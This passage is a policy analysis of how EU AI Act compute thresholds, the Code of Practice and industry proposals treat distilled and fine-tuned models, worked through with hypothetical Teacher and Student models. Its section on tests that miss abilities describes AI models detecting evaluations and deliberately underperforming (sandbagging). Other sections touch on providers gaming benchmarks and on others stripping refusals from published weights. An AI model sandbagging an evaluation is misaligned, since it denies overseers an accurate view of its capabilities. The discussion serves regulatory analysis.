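The first proposal would cover both Student and Outside student everywhere, because it sets no minimum size for the student and no minimum share of text from the teacher. It would not address a teacher just below the threshold. The second proposal would cover both students in the EU but neither in the United States.

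Pistillo and Villalobos thought either fix would be easy to enforce, because at the end of 2024 fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP and fewer than 40 had trained one above 10^24. That argument is weaker now that *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. A threshold of 10^24 would cover many more. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves point out that distillation is cheap enough for the number of developers to grow quickly, and a team of six made Orca, one of their examples.

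### Where the tenfold saving comes from

To adjust a threshold fairly, a regulator would need to know this ratio:

saving = compute that ordinary training would need for the same ability ÷ compute used to train the student

Pistillo and Villalobos put it at "up to ~10x", based on the following results.

| Model | Year | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Kickstarted game-playing agents | 2018 | Matched ordinary training in 9.58 times fewer steps |
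| DistilBERT | 2019 | 40% smaller than its teacher, BERT |
| TinyBERT | 2019 | 7.5 times smaller than BERT |
| "Reincarnated" game-playing agents | 2022 | 10 to 15 times less compute to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |
| MiniLLM | 2023 | 60% less compute for the same performance |
| Orca | 2023 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA | 2023 | 50 times less compute, with a 7-billion-parameter teacher |

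Most of these are poor evidence for a language model like Student. BERT's standard version has about 110 million parameters, so Student is roughly 180 times larger. The agents learned by reinforcement learning in games. The largest distilled language model whose size they give is Orca, with 13 billion parameters.

Several of the results also measure something other than the ratio in the formula. TinyBERT's figure measures model size, and a smaller model can still take a lot of compute if it trains on more text. Orca compares the student with its teacher, which is of little use to a regulator unless the two are equally capable. Of the language-model results, MiniLLM's comes closest to measuring the ratio, and its 60% reduction in compute gives a multiplier of only 2.5. That multiplier would put Student at 3.0×10^24 FLOP, well below the EU threshold, while MiniMA's multiplier of 50 would put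 it above the threshold, at 6×10^25.

Sources cite very different figures even for the same model. Pistillo and Villalobos cite DistilBERT for being 40% smaller than BERT. Epoch AI cites it for using 3% of BERT's training compute while keeping 97% of its abilities, which would be about a 33-fold saving if the lost abilities didn't matter. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that nobody designed these experiments to measure savings, and they call for better estimates. Until those exist, the multiplier is too uncertain to put in a law, because the choice of study would decide which models the law covers.

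### The 15% rule for fine-tuning

Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or in total over several rounds, because counting all of it would force regulators to track enormous numbers of trivial changes. They were writing partly about a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted.

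The figure is meant to be the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model's general ability. It comes from the 2022 *Chinchilla* paper, which measured how a language model's prediction error falls as compute increases:

1. The error varies by about 1% for reasons unrelated to compute.
2. A fall of about 2% is therefore enough to be 95% sure that an improvement is real.
3. If the error is proportional to compute^(−0.15), a 2% fall requires 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute.

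That is 14.4% more, which they round up to 15%.

The third step overlooks that only part of a language model's error falls as compute grows. As Busbridge and colleagues set out, the rest is irreducible because nobody can predict text perfectly. If four-fifths of the error were irreducible, a 2% fall in the total would need a 10% fall in the remaining fifth, and the developer would have to double the compute. The 15% figure is therefore probably too low by the rule's own logic.

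For narrow abilities, though, the 15% threshold may be too high. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a training method that greatly improved performance on particular tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the original compute. The distillation that worked well for DeepSeek's small models would also fall far below 15%.

For Teacher, the cutoff is 1.8×10^25 FLOP, or 6 trillion tokens, less than half the cutoff under the EU's one-third rule. Outside fine-tune used about 4% of Teacher's compute, so its own training wouldn't count, but Teacher's original run already puts it above both thresholds. The rule would make more difference to a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP. Another 2×10^25 would count and bring the total to 1.1×10^26, while another 1.2×10^25 would not count, even though the sum is above 10^26.

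### What industry and the Commission's outside experts would count

In 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, a consortium of large AI companies, published an *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. The brief doesn't mention distillation or teachers, so a developer has to work out from its general principles whether to count a teacher's compute.

Under one principle, models count as one only if developers trained them jointly, at least in part. Separately trained models don't, even if they run together in one product, as a chatbot and its safety filter do. Teacher and Student never trained jointly, so by this principle Student's total is 1.2×10^24 FLOP. But the Forum's reason for leaving out discarded versions of a model supports counting Teacher's compute. The Forum leaves them out because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them, whereas Student does include information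 from Teacher and was trained for that purpose.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* as outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They would count any computation that directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. If a teacher is frozen, meaning its weights no longer change, they would count the compute used to run it but not the compute used to train it. A teacher's training would count only if the teacher and student shaped each other during training.

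The experts agree with the Forum on ignoring discarded versions and counting all operations equally. They disagree about counting the teacher's passes when it supplies probabilities to the student. For the student model trained that way, the experts' framework gives 1.12×10^25 FLOP, nine times what the Forum's principles suggest.

When a teacher writes text, the experts would not count even the compute used to write it, because other developers could reuse the text for other models. They acknowledge that Recital 111 of the AI Act supports counting it. The distinction between text and probabilities also seems weak, because a teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student either, and a company can store and reuse them.

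The experts would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of total compute. Generating text with Teacher accounts for less than 1% of Outside student's total, so Outside student's developer could ignore it, but it accounts for 89% of Student's total. Real cases usually fall between these two examples. Epoch AI estimates that data generation for phi-4, a Microsoft model trained heavily on synthetic text, took about 25% of its pre-training compute.

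They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, which could help reveal an undisclosed teacher. But they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and at that level Student would be covered only if all of Teacher's training compute were counted.

### What distillation saves once the teacher has a price

Busbridge and colleagues, most of them at Apple, provide the best test of these options, because they compared distillation with ordinary training while charging for the teacher in different ways. Their formula, in the letters used above and with their expression for a forward pass simplified, is

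total = 6SD + a × 2TD + b × 6TE

where *a* is 1 if the cost of running the teacher counts and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* does the same for the cost of training it. The teacher's passes cover all D tokens because these students learned from its probabilities for existing English web text.

Three of the four combinations give Student the totals in the first three rows of the table of options. The fourth, which counts the teacher's training but not its passes, gives a total of 1.21×10^26. This option makes sense if a company stores the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students.

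The researchers trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's error from its size, its training data and its teacher's error, and used it to find the best way to use a given amount of compute.

When the teacher's compute was not counted, distillation beat ordinary training at modest compute budgets. Ordinary training always caught up given enough compute, though larger students needed more. If the budget also included training the teacher, ordinary training always produced a better model of the same size, because that compute could go directly to the student.

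This gives a rough upper limit on how much weight Teacher's training should get. If the result holds for Student, an ordinary model of 20 billion parameters trained with 1.31×10^26 FLOP would be at least as good. Counting all of Teacher's training therefore overstates what Student gained from it, possibly by a lot. For large students and budgets, the best plan splits the compute about equally between training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. Student's split is 1%, 8% and 91%, which makes sense only because Teacher has other uses.

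The same result makes the incognito loophole less attractive than it sounds. A company that hid Teacher and sold only Student would have spent over $80 million on training Teacher, when it could have gotten most of the same benefit, and probably more, by training Student directly. The loophole is worthwhile only if the company places a very high value on staying below the threshold or has several students to sell.

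But the Apple experiments measured error in predicting ordinary web text. DeepSeek's success with worked solutions suggests that a teacher may well contribute more to reasoning or dangerous expertise than the Apple results imply. The Apple experiments also used at most a twentieth as many tokens as Student trained on.

### Evidence from 2026

Research published this year mostly suggests that a teacher's compute is a poor measure of its student's ability. One teacher that Lu and Liu tested had the same 1.7 billion parameters and the same amount of training as its student, but a different random starting point. It raised the student's average accuracy on downstream tests by 1.5%. Counting the compute used to train and run this teacher would more than double the student's total. Doubling the amount of text in ordinary training instead raised accuracy by about 5%.

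Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, studied a newer method in which the student writes an answer and the teacher scores each token. They paired Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in all 25 combinations and tested them on mathematics. A bigger teacher helped only until it was about the student's size. The smallest student reached 40.8% with a teacher of 3 billion parameters but only 37.7% with one of 14 billion. If those two teachers had trained on equal amounts of text, adding their training compute to the students' totals would give the worse student about four times the compute of the better one.

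Whenever the teacher was smaller than the student, the student's best score was higher than the teacher's. The teacher's score is therefore not always an upper limit on the student's, although *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* treats it as one for students trained to reproduce the teacher's answers on a single task. In experiments with small Pythia models, *KDFP* (2026) also found that a larger teacher mostly didn't help.

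*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) offers some newer support for a tenfold saving, citing the Qwen3 developers' report that distillation took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results. That figure covers one late stage of training. If such a stage took 10^23 of Student's 1.2×10^24 FLOP, multiplying that stage by ten would bring the total to 2.1×10^24 FLOP, not the 1.2×10^25 produced by multiplying all of Student's compute by ten.

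Savings of this kind also depend on what researchers leave out of the count. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16.42 chip-hours for its method and 18.75 and 36.88 for two alternatives. These figures cover only the student's training, not the reinforcement learning that prepares the teacher, which uses situations the student gets into. Under the framework of Erben and colleagues, that preparation should arguably count because it depends on the student's state. If companies start tailoring teachers to particular students, the case for leaving out a teacher's training will be much weaker.

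### Counting one training run several times

Adding a teacher's training would put the same 1.2×10^26 operations in the totals of Teacher, Student and every other student. This double counting would be a mistake in a statistic about how much computing the industry uses, but a legal threshold applies to each model separately. The original training run of a published model already counts toward the totals of thousands of fine-tuned versions.

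Deciding where to stop counting is harder. Teacher may have learned from an earlier model, and its developer surely ran many experiments first. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it examined, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same is true of Teacher's developer, a rule that counted all contributing compute would more than double Teacher's own total, even before adding the compute of any earlier teacher.

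Dividing the teacher's training among its students avoids counting it more than once but creates a bad incentive. Adding a second student lowers Student's total from 1.31×10^26 to 7.1×10^25, so the company could get Student below 10^26 by distilling a second, worthless model, without making Student any less dangerous. Assigning each student a share based on how much of the teacher's total output it used would be harder to manipulate, but nobody knows that total until the company retires the teacher. If Teacher wrote 10^15 tokens in its lifetime, mostly for customers, Student's share of its training would be 1%.

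### Bought text and web text

An outside developer that trains a student model can't measure how much compute was used to train the teacher. Erben and colleagues add that even full disclosure wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to estimate the quality of the data a teacher generates from its training compute.

This objection is strong against adding the teacher's compute, but weaker against Pistillo and Villalobos's first fix, which depends only on whether the teacher is above the threshold. A buyer can often find that out, because the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, and California requires a public report when a developer releases a frontier model. An unreleased teacher might appear in neither place, but outsiders can't buy its text, so its students belong to the company that trained the teacher, which has all the figures.

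Web text is harder to handle because developers can't easily tell how much of it chatbots wrote, or which chatbots wrote it. A rule for any model that learned from a large teacher could apply to nearly every new model unless it set a minimum share of teacher-written text. The multiplier would have the same problem, because if every developer had to multiply its compute by ten, the rule would lower the threshold for everyone without treating distillation differently.

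A legislature could limit the rule to text that a developer knowingly generated or bought, but developers could then avoid finding out where their data came from. It could also require a minimum share, but this would have the same weakness as the 10% line in the 2025 export rule. A rule for a company's own teacher models would avoid most of these difficulties and would cover the incognito case.

### Weak students

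If Teacher's training compute counted, a model of 1 billion parameters trained on Student's 10 trillion tokens would total 1.3×10^26 FLOP, almost the same as Student. Such a model might be useful for little more than sorting emails, yet its maker could face the same duties as the maker of a flagship model. The Center for Data Innovation describes the general difficulty, which is that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses risky ones.

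Heim and Koessler propose using the compute threshold only as a first filter, which would partly address the problem of wrongly including weak students. The maker of a weak student would then only have to run a round of tests, a modest burden for a company that already tests the teacher. This answer is less convincing for a law that imposes its full duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold.

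The tests would have to measure more than general performance. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that good benchmark results can hide important losses and asks developers to measure and justify them. One student could match its teacher on a standard benchmark after losing its ability to refuse dangerous requests, while another could score badly and still be able to explain how to make a pathogen. No method of adding up compute can distinguish these students, because both could have the same total.

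## Duties that depend on what a model can do

Testing can reveal differences in ability between two student models with the same compute total. An evaluator can ask both the same questions about pathogens without knowing who wrote their training text or how much compute went into their teachers. The EU's AI Act already makes ability its main standard for systemic risk, and training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations only creates a presumption that a model meets it. A standard based on ability could also address Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small models may be as dangerous as large ones. But the Act compares each model with the best ones available, so some very capable students don't meet its standard.

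### Two routes to systemic risk

The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes the July 2026 amendments, lists two ways for a general-purpose model to enter the upper tier. The model can have "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, or the Commission can designate it for having equivalent capabilities or impact.

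In theory, the first route covers any student as capable as the best models, however little compute its training took. Article 51 makes benchmarks and other indicators the test, but the European Commission still has to specify them, and LexisNexis reports that the Commission gave the criteria for systemic risk a low priority for 2026. Until it specifies them, the Commission recognises only two events that oblige a provider to notify it: crossing 10^25 FLOP, and making a large enough modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

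If Student's maker published the training data and brought the model's total down to 1.2×10^24 FLOP, it would have no duty to notify, even if Student equalled the best model on the market. It might still have the systemic-risk duties, because under the guidelines these begin when a model meets the condition, not when the provider reports it. But without agreed benchmarks, it would be hard to tell when Student met the condition.

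Designation is the more realistic route for such a model. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by Prighter, lists the criteria as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, the types of input and output, benchmark results, and reach. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

Under these criteria, Student's 20 billion parameters and modest compute count against designation, while its data counts in favour because a flagship model wrote all 10 trillion tokens. Its reach might also count in favour, since a model that is cheap to run can attract more users than its teacher. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page calls for an overall assessment, so no single criterion is decisive. The Commission can also rely on impact instead of capabilities, so it could designate a very widely used Student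 even if Teacher was clearly more capable.

The Commission can start this process itself or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. The panel first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The arrival of much stronger models would be a good reason to ask.

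### The standard rises as models improve

The European Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact capabilities" to change as models improve and risks evolve. In July 2025, a statement on the Code of Practice at artificialintelligenceact.eu named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market. Newer models have since overtaken all three. A student model that equals o3 today therefore doesn't match the most advanced models, even though it has the capabilities that put o3 among them in 2025.

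Suppose that last year's best model scored 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, that Teacher scores 85 and that Student scores 65. Student scores higher than a model that was in the upper tier a year ago, but 20 points below Teacher. If Student's compute is below 10^25 FLOP, it stays outside the upper tier unless the Commission designates it. If its compute is above that threshold, its maker can contest the classification.

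Last year's model probably still has the full duties, even though the newer, stronger model could have none. A provider may argue against the presumption "with its notification", but Article 52 offers later reassessments only to providers of designated models.

The comparison also gives the first company an odd advantage. By releasing Teacher, it raises the standard for Student. If it kept Teacher secret, Student might itself be among the most advanced models with recorded results, and so more likely to qualify. (The Commission would probably know about Teacher from the company's notification, and it isn't clear whether "recorded" covers results that only the company and the regulator have seen.)

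There is a reasonable case for a rising standard in some fields, such as computer security, where defenders can use the newest models too. A student model that finds the same software flaws as last year's flagship adds little danger once people have fixed those flaws. The case is much weaker for biological weapons, because instructions that help someone make a pathogen don't become less useful when a better model exists.

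### Contesting the classification

At 1.12×10^25 FLOP, Student is just above the threshold, and its maker could try to show that it isn't one of the most advanced models. The Commission cites scaling analyses, which predict ability from quantities such as compute, as one way to forecast benchmark results. That method would be misleading for Student, because a curve fitted to ordinary models trained with 1.2×10^24 FLOP leaves out whatever Teacher's text adds. Results from earlier students of about the same size, trained on text from a comparable teacher, would be much better evidence.

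The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. If the Commission intends to reject them, it sends a draft decision, and the provider can respond and see the Commission's file. A provider whose arguments succeed must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if the company later trains Student on a large set of Teacher's best solutions. The Commission can still designate the model later.

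Existing or planned safeguards don't help a provider at this stage. A Student that refuses every question about pathogens may still be capable of answering them, and the classification depends on that capability. The refusals count later, when the provider has to show that it has reduced the risk. This seems right, especially for small models, because a company may later publish the weights, and anyone could then train the model to stop refusing.

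A bigger weakness is that a provider has a reason to want its model to score badly. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to assess such capabilities, partly with the aim of preventing companies from strategically underperforming on benchmarks. The Commission can also request access to a model for its own evaluations and, if necessary, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, according to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

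### "Similarly safe or safer" models

A model in the upper tier needs a risk assessment, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out how to do one. The Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed it. Before release, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks, tests the model, estimates how likely and severe the harm could be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators normally test the model too.

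Repeating all of this for every smaller or compressed version would waste a lot of effort. The Code therefore reduces the work for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which the company compares with a "safe reference model". A reference model must meet these conditions:

- It has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its report. A model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 qualifies without this step.
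- The company knows enough about it. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another company's model, it assumes this only if the signatory has everything it would need to do the full assessment, including the weights.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference model on each risk separately. The Code always requires signatories to consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Student could therefore pass the comparison on cyberattacks but fail it on biological weapons.

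The table assumes that Teacher is a valid reference model, that Student is itself in the upper tier, and that the first company runs all three models on its own servers.

| Condition for the new model | Compressed copy | Student |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different way of causing the harm | Met | Probably met |
| No higher score on any relevant lightweight benchmark, apart from minor gains that don't raise the risk | Almost certainly met | Probably met, but needs testing |
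| No known difference that would foreseeably raise the risk, including in safeguards | Met if its refusals survive the rounding | Met if the company gives it equivalent refusals and filters |
| Likely result | Similarly safe | Similarly safe only after more checks |

Publishing the weights could change both answers. If the first company kept Teacher closed but published Compressed copy, people could remove its refusals and run it without filters. The Code's sources of risk include how a company releases a model and how easily others can remove its guardrails. Compressed copy would almost certainly fail the first and third conditions, even though it scored no higher than Teacher on anything. The same applies to a published Student, which far more people could run.

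The maker of Outside fine-tune would have trouble using Teacher as its reference because, besides the weights, it would need information about Teacher's training and safeguards that only the first company is likely to have.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos illustrates this with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. He says that if a company trains all three together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little left to do for them. This is true of the most expensive work but slightly overstates the exemption. For a similarly safe model, the company can skip outside evaluation before release, free access for outside evaluators afterwards, and the public summary of its report. If the model qualifies as similarly safe for every risk, the company can also skip the report updates that its most capable models need every six months.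 It still has to identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office why the model meets the conditions.

Under a separate security exemption in the Code, a company doesn't have to protect a model's weights if the model is less capable than one that anybody can download. A distilled student model might well qualify if strong models were available to download at the time. The exemption makes sense for general ability, but less so for a small model with unusual expertise in one dangerous subject.

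If Teacher loses its status as a safe reference, for instance because it turns out to help people make weapons, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped for Student, which is a long time for a model on sale. However, the Code also gives a serious incident involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update a report, so the company couldn't ignore the news about Teacher for six months.

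The Code also seems to prevent a long chain of models, each compared only with the one before it. If the company distilled Student into a smaller model, it would probably have to compare that model with Teacher, because Student can't serve as the reference if the company skipped parts of the full assessment for it. Without this limit, each generation could be slightly riskier than the last, and the company could call every increase minor.

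The exemption for models released before the Code is harder to defend. If the first company had launched Teacher on 9 July 2025, Teacher could be a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment. Student would then be treated more lightly based on a comparison with a model that perhaps nobody had tested properly.

### Is a derived model no riskier than its source?

Lighter treatment makes sense only if the new model adds no risk, and being derived from a safe model doesn't guarantee that. The new model can even be more capable than the original. In experiments by Bao and colleagues, student models outscored their teachers whenever the teacher was smaller. The Code's benchmark condition handles this reasonably well because it depends on scores rather than on which model the new one came from.

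Refusals are harder to pass on than knowledge. Student learned from text, so it learned to refuse only if the text included refusals or the company taught them separately. Ten trillion tokens of useful explanations written by Teacher might pass on a great deal of knowledge but very little caution. Even a little fine-tuning might also disrupt refusals.

A less capable model can then be the more dangerous one. As a rough measure, take

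harmful answers = share of dangerous requests the model answers × share of those answers that are correct

Suppose a teacher model answers 2% of dangerous requests and gets 90% of those right, while its student answers 30% and gets 60% right. The teacher then gives correct answers to 1.8% of dangerous requests and the student to 18%. If someone removes the refusals from both models, the teacher gives more correct answers than the student, 90% against 60%. A company that sells access to the student should therefore worry mostly about how often it refuses. If the company publishes the weights, others can remove the refusals, so it should worry mostly about how accurately the model can answer.

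A comparison of ability scores would not show this tenfold increase. The Code's third condition covers it, since it mentions safeguards and propensities, but the wording is a bit loose. It requires that there be no *known* differences that would foreseeably raise the risk, and a company that never tests Student's refusals won't know of any. The requirement for a safety margin where information is lacking helps somewhat. It would be better to require companies to put the same dangerous requests to both models, with and without their refusals, which would take little extra work for a company that had already built the test for Teacher.

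### Thousands of variants

Regulators can't test every derived model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Under the Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations of a single risk. If each member of staff tested one model in that time, the unit could test about 400 a year. At that rate, testing the 80,000 modified versions of Llama that were on Hugging Face at the end of 2024 would take about 200 years.

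Companies face a smaller version of the same problem. Google released four Flash models in 106 days, or roughly one a month. Outside evaluators who started fresh on each model and took 20 working days would barely finish before the next one was released. The exemption for similarly safe models is a fair solution if the company has actually compared the models.

The best way to deal with versions made by other people is to test what they could turn the source model into. The Code requires signatories to assess their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks, and to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model. If the first company fine-tunes Teacher on pathogen data before release and finds that this makes the model dangerous, the company learns something about thousands of future versions. But this works only for changes the company can afford to try. The training behind Outside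 fine-tune would cost about $3.5 million at Heim and Koessler's prices, and no evaluator is likely to spend that on a single test.

### Testing at defined changes

Under the Code, a company must also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" throughout a model's life. It chooses these points in advance and can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the access it gives users. It must describe and justify them in its safety framework, which it must give to the AI Office. A material change in the model's abilities, in how people use it or in the tools it can access is a reason for a full reassessment. If the company made the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before putting the new version on the market.

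For derived models, sensible triggers would include storing the weights at lower precision, any training on dangerous subjects, a noticeable fall in refusals and a decision to publish. A trigger based on a short test of biological knowledge might catch the 5×10^21 FLOP of pathogen training, which a trigger based only on compute would miss and the EU's one-third rule also does not cover.

Leading developers already base their own safety policies on what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds (levels of dangerous ability) in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In principle, a distilled model can reach such a threshold as easily as one trained from scratch. A sample framework that METR (2025) published for companies to adapt has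 a section on similarly safe or safer models, and another METR version has one on "safely derived models".

Such frameworks bind only the companies that write them. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares eight developers and lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. Developers without a framework may be just as likely to distil a flagship model or build on published weights. Companies also choose their own trigger points, so the AI Office has to notice when a company has set them too far apart.

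### Tests that miss an ability

A high score on a test for a dangerous ability proves that the model has it, but a low score may only mean that the evaluator's method failed to bring it out. The model might need a different prompt, more time to reason or a little extra training. It might also detect the test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Measuring training compute avoids this problem because the number of operations used in training doesn't depend on how the model performs in a test.

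The Code requires evaluators to try to bring out the model's full ability through fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and extra computing time. Evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the company must leave a safety margin for whatever the tests missed. These requirements are demanding for a flagship model. But the comparison used to show that a model is "similarly safe" needs only lightweight benchmarks, which are the tests most likely to miss something.

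Knowing a model's ancestry can help here. If Teacher can explain how to make a pathogen and wrote all of Student's training text, an evaluator should suspect that Student can too, and should keep testing even if Student scores poorly once. The first company could also search the 10 trillion tokens for dangerous material, although it might miss knowledge scattered across many harmless-looking passages. An evaluator of Outside student has much less information, because that model's maker may not disclose what it bought.

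### When nobody controls the weights

A bad test result is of little use after a company has published a model's weights. The European Commission can ask the provider to withdraw or recall the model, but that doesn't delete copies on other people's computers. If someone else uses little compute to make a dangerous version and posts it anonymously, the EU's one-third rule probably doesn't make that person a provider, and regulators may not be able to find them anyway.

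After publication, the original company still has to monitor Teacher for as long as it offers the model. The Code suggests watching software repositories and public forums for patterns of use, which could show that people are removing Teacher's refusals or training it on dangerous subjects. The company might then decide not to publish its next model, but monitoring does little about the current one.

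A duty to test therefore can't prevent much harm after a model is published. Before publishing, a company should test the model without its refusals and after some hostile fine-tuning, because other people will soon be using it in that condition. For versions that appear later, it makes more sense to regulate whoever offers them to the public, as China does with chatbots. That would cover a business running Outside fine-tune for paying customers, but not someone running Compressed copy at home.
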